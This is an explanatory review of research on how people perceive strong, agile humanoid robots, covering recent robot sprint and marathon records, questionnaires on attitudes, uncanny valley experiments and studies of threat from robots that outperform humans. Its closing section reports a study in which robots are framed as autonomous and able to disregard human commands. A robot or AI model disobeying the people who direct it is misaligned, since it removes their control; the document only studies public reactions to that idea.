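# Public trust in and fear of strong, agile humanoid robots

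## What strong, agile robots can do, and how reactions to them are measured

Humanoid robots have a head, a trunk, two arms and usually two legs. For most of their history they walked slowly and often fell over. Current ones can run, jump, kick and stay upright after a shove, and millions of people have watched them do so, mostly on video. Psychologists and roboticists study whether people trust these robots, fear them, or both. Police departments, companies and lawmakers care about the answer because a robot that frightens people may be hard to use on a street or in a shop.

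### Humanoids, androids and robot dogs

Researchers draw the edges of the word "humanoid" in slightly different places. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, require a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms with capable hands, and two walking legs, and they treat robots on wheels or a fixed base as partial cases. They do not require a realistic face. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Humanoids*, describe a matter of degree, which depends on a robot's surface, its body parts, its facial features and how it gets around. By either standard Atlas, from the American company Boston Dynamics, is a humanoid, and so is the H2 from the Chinese company Unitree. (The H2 does have facial features, but it is still plainly a machine.)

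An android is a robot designed to pass for a human, with skin, hair and clothing. Journalists often use the word for other humanoid robots too. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026), for example, is about racing robots that aren't meant to pass for human. The distinction matters because a finding about a robot with silicone skin may not hold for one with visible motors.

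A quadruped, or robot dog, is a robot that walks on four legs. The best known is Boston Dynamics' Spot. According to Lemaignan and colleagues, agile four-legged robots came before agile two-legged ones. This is one reason so much of the research on reactions to agile robots concerns robot dogs.

Any of these can be a *visibly capable robot*, meaning one whose strength, speed or agility an onlooker can see, whatever its software can do. The definition sets software aside because robots' bodies and abilities have not advanced together. Legged robots run and jump much better than they did a decade ago, but their skill with their hands lags far behind.

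### What the machines could do in 2026

Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing in 2025 and six finished, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026 the winning robot, from the phone maker Honor, took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than the human world record. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* that one robot fell at the start line. About 40% of the robots navigated the course autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control.

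Four months later, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. It and several of its rivals then crashed into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers. A record run the day before had ended in the same barrier. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported that Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said then that the harder questions were whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Those abilities matter much more to pedestrians than sprint time does.

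The larger humanoids are about as big as a large adult. Atlas is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms. According to Boston Dynamics' sales sheet *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), it can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 for longer. Unitree's H2 is 1.82 metres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms, and a note under its specifications warns buyers to keep people at a safe distance. Unitree's smaller G1 is 1.32 metres tall, about the height of an eight-year-old, and weighs 35 kilograms, by MIT's figures. Reactions to "humanoids" can therefore be reactions to machines whose weights differ by a factor of two or three.

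Very few people have stood next to a strong, agile humanoid robot. The two largest makers, AGIBOT and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, a tiny number for the whole world. Experts say that humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots smash human records in 100m sprint and high jump*). The public knows these robots mainly from video clips, many of which come from the manufacturers.

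A single clip can give a misleading impression of what a robot can do. In October 2026 Unitree released a video in which its new H2-X kicks in a car door, lifts the front of a vehicle and does a flip off a platform about four metres high. At a live show the next day the H2-X botched a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo, drawing mixed reactions* (2026). Someone who saw only the company's video would have formed a very different idea of the robot from someone who saw only footage of the show.

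Some clips show robots that the public will never meet. In November 2026, Boston Dynamics showed an Atlas with wheels for feet landing a spinning jump on its first attempt, but the company says the wheeled version is a research platform that it will not sell, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). Viewers also usually cannot tell who is controlling a robot. The standard Atlas can work autonomously or be controlled by a person using a virtual-reality headset or a tablet, and these could look much the same from the outside.

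### Six reactions that go by the name of fear

Bad reactions to robots are of at least six kinds, with different causes, though headline writers tend to call them all "fear".

*Eeriness* is the uneasy sense that something about a figure is off. The uncanny valley hypothesis holds that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots seem almost human, when they become eerie and liking drops sharply. Harmless things, such as wax figures, can also be eerie.

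*Fear of injury* requires danger, or at least the thought of it. A person fears that a particular robot might hurt them, for example that 90 kilograms of metal might topple onto them or hit them with an arm. This fear has some basis in engineering, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall over, unlike an industrial arm bolted to the floor. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, mentions a robot that kicked a small child during a performance in China, but also says that manufacturers knew of no serious injury or death.

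*Realistic threat* is the belief that robots in general endanger people's safety, jobs or resources. A person can hold this belief even when no robot is nearby. *Identity threat* is the belief that robots undermine what makes humans distinct. A sprinter whose job is secure might still feel it on seeing a robot beat Bolt's time. Psychologists adapted both ideas from research on hostility between groups of people.

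Trust here means willingness to rely on a robot, or on those who run it, when something is at stake. Someone who *distrusts the robot* expects it to malfunction, while someone who *distrusts the operator* may expect it to work perfectly for people whose aims they dislike. Governments can have this second attitude too. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids, citing national security. That concern is about who makes the robots, and it would remain even if they all worked perfectly. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a humanoid can act safely and whose authority it acts under.

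A woman might watch Atlas do a backflip on her phone, find it marvellous and not at all creepy, and send the clip to her friends, yet not want that robot on the pavement outside her flat at eleven at night. These reactions are consistent, because the robot in the video can't fall on her and she knows whose engineers are in charge of it. If she met it outside her flat, all 90 kilograms of it could fall on her, and she wouldn't know who was steering it or what happened to the pictures from its cameras.

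If a solid fence stood between her and the robot, her fear of injury should mostly go, but the cameras could still see her. If there were no fence and she learned that a neighbour she likes was operating the robot, she would worry less about the operator, but the robot would be just as heavy. Neither change affects what she thinks robots will do to her brother's warehouse job. A newspaper could describe her as a fan or an opponent of robots and support either description with a genuine quotation from her.

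Real people mix their reactions in much the same way. Li Yanfeng, an education worker who came to watch the Beijing games in August 2026, told Ibrahim and Chan that she had at first resisted artificial intelligence because it might displace humans. She now thought its development was unstoppable and had decided to come and take a look. Her account shows curiosity and perhaps resignation, but she doesn't say that the realistic threat has gone away.

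*Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels near a robot, which can differ from how safe the robot actually is. People may be nervous around a robot that couldn't hurt them. They may also relax too early. Lemaignan and colleagues warn that people often trust a robot that looks and acts human before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

### Four questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure these reactions by having people fill in forms. Four of the forms turn up again and again.

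*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced the five Godspeed questionnaires, one for each quality in its title. People rate a robot, or their own state while near it, on scales between two opposite adjectives, such as "fake" and "natural" for anthropomorphism or "anxious" and "relaxed" for perceived safety. The questionnaires are short and widely used, but *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, gives them 23% on a checklist of good practice in building such instruments. The low score means that their makers skipped or did not report many of the recommended steps, though findings from Godspeed can still be correct.

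Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in Japan published the older Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) in 2006, more than a decade before Atlas did its first backflip on video. People rate how far they agree with 14 statements about dealing with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions. One statement is "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." Respondents usually aren't asked about a particular robot, so they may imagine anything from a vacuum cleaner to the Terminator.

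In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which Colleen Carpinella and colleagues published in 2017, people rate how well each of 18 words fits a robot. The words are grouped into warmth, competence and discomfort. The discomfort group is the most relevant to strong, agile robots, but its scores are hard to interpret because it includes both "strange" and "dangerous". A robot that looks odd but harmless might get the same discomfort score as one that looks normal but could break someone's arm.

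The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS), from Mika Koverola and colleagues in 2022, measures how people feel around robots separately from how they expect robots to affect society. HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) lists four parts: comfort and enjoyment around robots, unease and anxiety around them, hopes for robots in general, and worries about robots in general. People respond on a scale from one to seven to personal statements such as "I can trust a robot" and societal ones such as "Widespread use of robots is going to take away jobs from people."

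A woman who watches a clip of Atlas on her phone could honestly report a different reaction on each of the four questionnaires. On Godspeed, filled in right after the clip, she circles "relaxed" because she is on her sofa. On RoSAS, she rates Atlas as highly competent. On NARS, she agrees that she would be nervous standing in front of a robot, because she now imagines meeting one on the pavement. On GAToRS, she worries about jobs. A researcher who used only one questionnaire would report that she was calm, impressed, nervous or worried, depending on which one it was.

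Scores from different questionnaires cannot be used interchangeably, even after conversion to a common range, because the answers are about different things. Respondents may be judging one robot on a screen or robots in general, and they may be reporting a current feeling or making a forecast about the labour market.

There is some evidence that the differences show up in practice. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, gave GAToRS to 22 firefighters, medics and other emergency workers from eight countries. Only one had personal feelings about robots that were more negative than positive, but three were more worried than hopeful about robots in society. The group was tiny and well disposed to robots, so the proportions are little evidence of what the public thinks, but the results do show that someone can be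 comfortable around robots and still expect harm from them. Spatola (2023), in *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)*, drew on earlier scales to build a new one and examined which answers rose and fell together. The answers formed three clusters: anxiety about robots, acceptance of them, and a tendency to see them as humanlike. If the older scales had all measured one general attitude, a single cluster should have been enough.

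None of the four questionnaires yields a separate score for identity threat or for distrust of whoever operates the robot. Researchers who want to measure either have to add their own questions, which makes their results harder to compare. The lack of an operator score is a serious problem for studies of police patrol robots, because people may object to the police department and hardly to the robot.

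A community's tolerance of a robot is usually called *social license*, the informal public acceptance that an activity needs in addition to legal permission. It can't be inferred from any individual's score. A company may have every permit it needs to run humanoids on a city's pavements and still lack social license if enough residents object that the company or the city feels it has to stop.

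## Experiments on human likeness: the uncanny valley

Most research on eeriness goes back to a graph that Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, drew in 1970. Hardly anyone noticed it at the time. The authorised English translation is Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*.

### Mori's curve

The horizontal axis of the graph is human likeness. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that translators first rendered as "familiarity" and now render as "affinity". Mori put an industrial robot near the origin because people feel little for an arm that only extends and rotates. He put a toy robot with a face and limbs halfway up the first peak. After that peak, the curve drops steeply below zero. Near the bottom, Mori put a prosthetic hand so realistic that people take it for a real one until they shake it and find it cold and limp. The curve then climbs to a second, higher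 peak, where he put healthy people.

Mori thought that movement would make the curve's peaks higher and its valley deeper, so some machines would become more appealing and others eerier. He called a switched-off industrial robot "just a greasy machine", but expected people to warm to it once its gripper moved like a human hand. He expected the prosthetic hand to seem eerier once its fingers moved. Mori also described a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, which smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles. The smile turned creepy when the robot made it at half speed.

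Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, not the second. The advice may be good, but he based the curve on experience and conjecture, without measurements. According to *No Place for Robots*, a critique of the essay, people have since come to treat the valley almost as a natural law.

### Why almost-human figures might be eerie

One explanation is *mismatched features*. A lifelike head on a metal body is eerie because the parts don't belong together. If this is right, mismatched parts should be eerie even when people know they are looking at a robot.

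According to the *category ambiguity* hypothesis, people are uneasy when they can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine. If so, eeriness should be greatest for the figures that people are slowest and least accurate at sorting, and should decrease as figures become easier to recognize as either one.

Two other explanations appeal to self-protection. One is *disease avoidance*, in which a nearly human figure with something wrong about it triggers an evolved defence against infection, so people should report disgust. The other is that androids are *reminders of death*, so the more corpse-like ones should be more disturbing. Mori suggested something similar. He described dying as a fall from the graph's second peak into the valley, and thought eeriness was part of the instinct for self-preservation. The idea is hard to test because, as Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015)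 point out in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, corpses and zombies are horrifying for reasons besides being almost human.

The last explanation concerns *attributing a mind to a machine*. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that people are unsettled by a machine that seems to have conscious experiences, and by a person who seems to lack them. The machine doesn't need a humanlike body to have this effect. Among other things, they asked people to react to a written description of a supercomputer.

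Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for mismatch and too few studies of category ambiguity to judge it. The evidence for disease avoidance is thinner. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, found that measures of disgust did pick up the valley, but less strongly than measures of threat or of eeriness itself. (They also found no significant effect in studies that swapped features between faces, which is awkward for the mismatch account.)

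### The 2017 picture-viewing experiment

Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tested mismatch and ambiguity against each other. They showed 60 photographs to 72 people from Tufts University and the surrounding area, with an average age of about 20. Each picture stayed up for 12 seconds unless the viewer pressed the space bar, which replaced it with a blank screen for the remaining time. Afterwards, viewers explained why they had or hadn't pressed the bar and rated how eerie the figure was.

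The photographs came in six groups of ten. The mechanical humanoids included REEM-C, a clearly mechanical robot with a head, arms and legs. The mismatched robots mostly paired a machine body with a lifelike head. The androids were copies of people, so lifelike that viewers misclassified about a quarter of them. The other three groups showed ordinary people, people with bionic prostheses, and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye. Thirty other participants had earlier rated 120 candidate photographs, and the team kept the ones that fitted their groups best.

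| Figure in the photograph | Average eeriness | Viewings ended early | Share of those ended because the viewer was unnerved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical humanoids | 2.50 | 30% | 8% |
| Mismatched robots | 6.09 | 46% | 52% |
| Androids | 3.57 | 32% | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.26 | 37% | 3% |
| People with bionic prostheses | 4.50 | 27% | 9% |
| People in black lenses | 6.05 | 48% | 51% |

Strait and colleagues combined the four odd groups into one "highly humanlike" category, which had an average eeriness of 5.05. Mechanical humanoids scored 2.50 and ordinary people 1.26, so the result has the shape of a valley. But half of the figures in the middle category were human beings who were unusual in some way, and it is hard to justify calling them almost human.

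The results for the robots alone are more informative. Androids were the hardest to tell from people, yet they were only about one point eerier than mechanical humanoids, and viewers removed the two about equally often. The mismatched robots were far eerier, although viewers almost never misclassified them. For robots, then, mismatch explained eeriness much better than ambiguity did. The results for people in black lenses seemed to support ambiguity, but viewers also found them the most atypical of the human groups, so the human half of the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

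Pressing the space bar was a poor measure of aversion by itself. Viewers dismissed images of ordinary people more often than images of mechanical robots, and mostly said they were bored. They kept looking at people with prostheses more than at anyone else, usually because they were interested, even though they found them fairly eerie. Without the follow-up question about viewers' reasons, a researcher might have concluded that ordinary people were more repellent than robots.

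The participants also filled in the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. None of the 48 correlations between their scores and their reactions was significant. Strait and colleagues inferred that more experience with robots is unlikely to remove the uncanny valley. That inference goes well beyond the data, because a questionnaire about attitudes doesn't measure experience, and with 72 people the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

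### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The overall effect was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

That figure is probably too high. Small studies reported much bigger effects than large ones, and when the team removed the 66 least precise results, the effect fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise eligible studies that didn't report enough information, mostly about nonsignificant results. The pattern of significance levels still suggests the effect is real, but 0.68 is the safer estimate of its size.

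Where possible, Diel and colleagues also calculated each side of the valley separately. The difference was 1.34 between valley figures and fully human ones, but only 0.64 between valley figures and more artificial ones. The distinctive part of Mori's hypothesis is that making a robot more human can make people's reactions worse. The second difference is the better test of this, because people tend to rate human beings above machines whether or not there is a valley.

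Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, were much more cautious, concluding that the data could neither confirm nor refute Mori's central claim. They collected 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants in all. Liking rose with human likeness at the low and middle levels, then flattened out about three quarters of the way up the scale. They found no drop, but almost none of the robots were in the range where Mori predicted one. On a five-point scale of human likeness, the median rating was 2.61 and the highest was 4.14.

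Most of the difference between the two teams' results comes from what their participants looked at, though the abstracts alone might suggest that one team found the valley and the other failed to. Diel and colleagues included distorted faces, computer-animated characters and *morphs*, which are pictures that blend a robot or doll with a person in steps. Researchers had often made these to reach the valley. Mara and colleagues accepted only real robots, seen in person or in faithful reproductions such as photographs and videos. A third of their ratings were of a single model, NAO, a small and obviously mechanical humanoid. Their collection therefore covers the first hill of the curve but not the valley after it.

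The measures differed too. Mara and colleagues used the Godspeed scale for likeability, whereas Diel and colleagues included 53 measures, among them ratings of eeriness. People can like a figure and still find it eerie. Diel and colleagues' example is the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*, a kindly character who looks uncanny because of the animation. They found that positive ratings such as likeability were the worst at detecting the drop between artificial figures and almost-human ones. So even if the 49 studies had included more androids, the Godspeed scale might have missed part of the effect.

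Neither meta-analysis includes much evidence on meeting a robot in person. Most of the evidence for a large effect comes from people looking at screens. Diel and colleagues found only one paper that used real-life encounters, and its effect wasn't significant. When they looked only at studies of existing figures in standardised poses and framing, the effect was still sizeable at 0.82, but it was based on only four results and the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.77.

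### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, turned category ambiguity into an equation. Their observer has a rough idea of how humanlike a typical robot is and how humanlike a typical person is. The observer's affinity for a figure with human likeness *y* is

$$A(y) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid y)\,\log p(y \mid c)$$

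where *c* is either "robot" or "human". The logarithm says how well the figure fits a category, and the factor in front says how strongly the observer believes that the figure belongs there. An in-between figure is a poor example of a robot and a poor example of a human, so its score is low whichever way the observer leans. In one of their simulations a typical robot sits at 0 and a typical human at 10. With those settings the robot's affinity works out at about −2.2, the human's at about −1.5, and that of a figure at 6 at about −3.8, which is the valley.

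The team then showed morphs of robot and human faces to 33 adults. Ratings of familiarity (the older translation of Mori's term) dipped in the middle, and blurring the morphs made the dip shallower, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that giving people a vaguer idea of what robots look like would raise ratings of the in-between faces, but it didn't. This replicates the valley only for still faces, and the valley is easy to find with morphs. Diel and colleagues note that the intermediate faces may be unpleasant because nobody designed them to look good.

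The final rise in Mori's curve, to the second peak, looks less certain. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) asked participants how comfortable they would feel in a shop staffed by different kinds of assistant. The average was 3.92 for an imperfectly humanlike robot, 5.35 for a perfectly humanlike one and 9.11 for a human. Perfecting the appearance increased comfort, as Mori expected, but closed less than a third of the gap between the imperfect robot and the human. Participants knew that the perfectly humanlike assistant was a robot, and were less comfortable with it for that reason.

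Brain recordings so far don't support the uncanny valley either. Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, showed participants photographs of androids and of people in silicone masks. Participants found these harder to tell from real faces than mechanical robots or Halloween masks, but their brain responses to them weren't convincingly different from those to real faces. People could still feel unease that this method doesn't detect.

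Some newer papers report on whether eeriness affects what people would do. In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) had 519 people imagine resetting a faulty home robot that begged them not to. Each participant saw a robot with a human, ambiguous or obviously robotic face. The type of face did not significantly affect their willingness to reset it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, includes a study in which 69 French and Japanese participants watched videos of the humanoid WABIAN-2R. The robot's attractiveness, not its eeriness, was the main predictor of whether they would accept it in a workplace. Both results come from imagined situations, but they suggest that a high eeriness score does not necessarily mean people will reject a robot.

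### Moving and still robots

Little evidence supports the claim that movement deepens the valley. In 2015, Kätsyri and colleagues found no consistent evidence for it. In 2022, Mara and colleagues found that people rated moving robots about a third of a point more humanlike than still ones on a five-point scale, but no more likeable. Movement didn't significantly change the shape of the curve either.

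This was a weak test, though. Only 19 of the ratings were of still robots, and the people coding the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. More importantly, the collection had almost no robots near the valley, so the data could not have shown whether movement makes androids eerier.

How a figure moves seems to matter more than whether it moves. Diel and colleagues did find an effect in studies that distorted the natural motion of animated figures. In *Reality Check* (2026), an experiment with animated avatars, realistic bodies seemed eerie unless they moved well, whereas a stick figure's eeriness stayed comparatively low however it moved. Viewers apparently expect human movement only from bodies that look human.

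Theories conflict on how people respond to humanlike movement on a body that is plainly a machine, which is the case that matters for Atlas. Mori expected such movement to increase affinity, as with the industrial robot's gripper. A second version of the model from Honda and colleagues has separate scores for appearance and motion, and affinity falls as the difference between them grows. In their simulations, a mechanical body that moves like a person loses as much affinity as a human-looking body that moves like a machine. They haven't tested this version on people.

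The stick figure is some evidence for Mori's side, as is *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), in which 21 people judged how humanlike a robot's movements were as it wrote letters of the alphabet. On average, they mildly preferred humanlike behaviour (3.76 out of 5) and were closer to neutral on trust (3.24). But writing letters is unthreatening, and none of these experiments used a 90-kilogram robot that can jump.

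### What the curve can explain about Atlas and Spot

Like most current humanoids, Atlas doesn't look nearly human. Mori's curve would place these robots on the first slope, where people should like robots more as they look more human. The evidence on similar machines fits that. Mechanical humanoids were the least eerie robots in the 2017 experiment, and most of the robots that Mara and colleagues examined had favourable ratings. People who fear Atlas probably don't fear it for the reason Mori described.

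The uncanny valley graph of human likeness hardly applies to Spot. Animal figures can also produce an uncanny valley. In four studies of them, Diel and colleagues found an average effect of 1.94, larger than the one for humanlike figures. But Spot has no head or fur, and is about as far from looking almost like a real dog as Atlas is from looking almost like a real person.

A humanoid with a face, such as Unitree's H2, could still seem eerie if the face were lifelike enough to clash with its machine body. Of the robot combinations Strait and colleagues tested, a lifelike head on a machine body was the eeriest. Researchers don't know exactly where the valley begins, and *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* suggests that the border may shift with conditions. Mara and colleagues cite one study from 2020 that found an additional valley elsewhere on the scale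 of human likeness. If other teams confirm a dip among mechanical-looking robots, the case for exempting Atlas will be weaker.

Unease about Atlas could also come from attributing a mind to it, since that explanation doesn't depend on skin or a face. A robot that staggers after a shove and then returns to its task may seem to want something. The experiments on human likeness weren't designed to test whether that impression makes people uneasy, or whether it does so more than the robot's speed or its superiority at human skills.

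Some of the questionnaires also mix eeriness with fear, as the discomfort score in RoSAS does. In one study that Diel and colleagues reviewed, ratings of "eerie" and "uncanny" rose and fell with ratings of threat. Of the multi-word scales for feelings that they compared, the one with the largest effect combined "eerie" with "threatening", "dominant" and "harmless". Nobody has shown that any of these measures separates eeriness from ordinary fear, so part of what researchers report as an uncanny valley could be worry about getting hurt.

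## Experiments on robots that outperform humans

Atlas looks too mechanical to be eerie in the way Mori described, so people who are uneasy about it may be reacting to what it can do. A robot that is stronger and faster than the people watching it could frighten them whatever it looks like. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for about a decade, mostly by telling people that robots outperform humans and then asking how threatened they feel.

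### Robots as a rival group

These experiments draw on a theory of how an ingroup ("us") reacts to an outgroup ("them"). The outgroup can pose a realistic threat, for example to jobs or safety, or an identity threat. Ability matters most obviously to realistic threat, because a capable outgroup is a stronger competitor. Identity threat depends more on similarity, because people want their own group to be favorably distinct from others and become uneasy when another group grows too similar. Robots could become too similar by looking human or by doing things that only humans used to do.

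The two threats lead to different predictions about Atlas. A robot with visible motors can take a warehouse job or break someone's arm as easily as one with silicone skin. So if realistic threat bothers people most, Atlas's strength should worry them despite its mechanical look. If they mainly dislike robots that blur the boundary between humans and machines, that look should reassure them.

It isn't obvious that a theory about ethnic and national groups applies to machines. Nobody treats forklifts as a rival group, for example, even though they are much stronger than people. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten argue in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016) that robots are a special case because people compare themselves with robots when they think about what makes humans human.

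Even for human groups, the evidence on which threat matters more is mixed. A likely reason, given in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), is that the two threats usually rise and fall together, so correlational studies can't separate them. The paper's own evidence that realistic threat dominates comes from simulated agents, which is a weak basis for claims about people.

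### The documentary experiment

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, ran the main experiment on superior ability. Each of their 311 US participants watched one of four versions of a four-minute documentary-style film. Every version had a narrator who described recent advances, a one-minute interview with a robot, and real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after elderly people.

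Some viewers saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android made to look like its engineer. The others saw one with NAO, a small and obviously mechanical humanoid, filmed so that the two robots looked about the same size. Both spoke with the same recorded voice. In half of the films, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at physical tasks such as weightlifting and tennis, and mental tasks such as chess. In the other half, they claimed only that robots could do these tasks.

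Viewers then rated how much realistic threat and identity threat *robots in general* posed. They also rated their support for a US government robotics programme and for spending taxpayers' money on robotics research.

| Robot interviewed | Claim about its ability | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
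| Android | No comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Small humanoid | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Small humanoid | No comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

When the film included the claim that robots outperform humans, viewers of the android perceived more realistic threat than viewers of NAO (4.88 against 4.25) and more identity threat (4.56 against 3.65). Each gap is at least half the typical spread of the answers. When the film included no comparison with humans, the ratings differed little between the two robots.

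The interaction between appearance and ability had an eta squared of .02 for both threats, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Other factors, presumably including what people already thought of robots, accounted for the rest. The film noticeably changed the average answers but would poorly predict how threatened any one viewer felt.

Support for research showed the same interaction in reverse. The claim of superiority lowered support from 5.94 to 5.12 among people who saw the android. Among people who saw NAO, support was higher with the claim than without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

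The NAO result matters most for Atlas. Among people who had seen this plainly mechanical humanoid, average realistic threat and identity threat were both slightly lower with the claim that robots outperform humans than without it. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.65 to +0.17 points for the change in realistic threat. The claim might therefore have raised realistic threat a little, but probably by much less than the 0.55 points it added for the android. For identity threat, the interval is about −0.59 to +0.41, so a larger increase is possible.

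Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior ability alone to increase threat. They suggest that people may see a superior humanoid as a functional machine that humans control, but didn't ask viewers whether they saw it that way.

The result may not apply directly to Atlas, because the robots in the interviews only talked and moved their heads a little, without lifting a weight or hitting a tennis ball. Viewers do seem to have believed them. In a pilot study with 85 other people, NAO scored 5.71 out of 7 for physical capability, about the same as the android. But believing that a robot is strong is very different from watching the 90-kilogram Atlas land a backflip.

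Both versions of the film also described the robots as able to lift weights and play tennis. The experiment therefore compared robots that outperform humans with merely capable robots, and it didn't test weak ones. The claim of superiority covered both chess and tennis, so the results can't separate the effects of mental and physical superiority. Physical superiority may be less of a threat to people's sense of being special, since cheetahs have always outrun humans and this bothers few people.

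### Looking too much like a person

Ferrari and colleagues tested the identity side of the theory. They showed each of 182 Italians photographs of one type of robot and asked how much damage it might do to humans and human identity. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots with no human shape, 2.62 for two-legged humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between mechanical robots and humanoids was not quite statistically significant.

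In a second study, 51 students, nearly all women, saw all three types and also rated how much each one blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Blurring accounted for part of the difference in expected damage, as the theory predicts. Humanoids scored above mechanical robots on both measures but below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people disagreed that humanoids would do damage or blur the boundary. The mechanical robots, which worried people least, included a four-legged machine that Toshiba built for the Fukushima nuclear plant, the closest thing to a robot dog in these studies.

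The damage score measures more than identity threat. One of its four statements is about robots lessening the value of human existence, but others are about people using the robot for evil and robots soon controlling humans. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this mixture, and found that answers to the four statements were closely correlated.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, repeated the work with 55, 60 and 67 participants, most of them young women, and largely confirmed its findings. But with a new set of pictures, human appearance no longer explained the difference between mechanical robots and humanoids. They also tested whether attributing a mind to a robot blurs the boundary as looking human does, and the results were inconsistent.

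One of their smaller findings is relevant to Atlas because it doesn't concern skin or hair. In both studies that measured it, people who credited humanoids with more agency, meaning capacities such as thought and self-control, also tended to expect them to do more damage. The correlations were weak (.31 and .26) and can't show which belief came first.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, had 350 people in China read one of two texts about robots' agency. One said robots had reached a remarkable level of agency and gave ChatGPT and its Chinese rival Ernie Bot as examples. The other said robots' agency was still low and gave the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Spot, an agile robot dog, as examples. Readers of the first text felt more threat to human distinctiveness (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7). Since the chatbots in that text have no bodies, this suggests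 that robots can seem to threaten human distinctiveness without any athletic ability. It isn't evidence of how people would react to meeting Spot, because the text told readers what to make of it.

In another experiment, with 240 people, those who read the high-agency text rated agency as less essential to being human than those who read the low-agency text (4.65 against 5.20). Xu and colleagues interpret this as a defence in which people preserve the distinction between themselves and machines by giving less weight to abilities in which machines have caught up. If people do the same with running and jumping, robots' sprint records may hurt human pride very little.

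### Robots that can ignore commands

If people tolerated NAO's superiority because they assumed humans were in control, removing that assumption should make robots more threatening. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often explained more of the change in attitudes than identity threat did.

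The description of the autonomous robots combined working without supervision with being able to disobey. The ability to disobey may have caused most of the fear, since robot vacuum cleaners also work without supervision and frighten hardly anyone.

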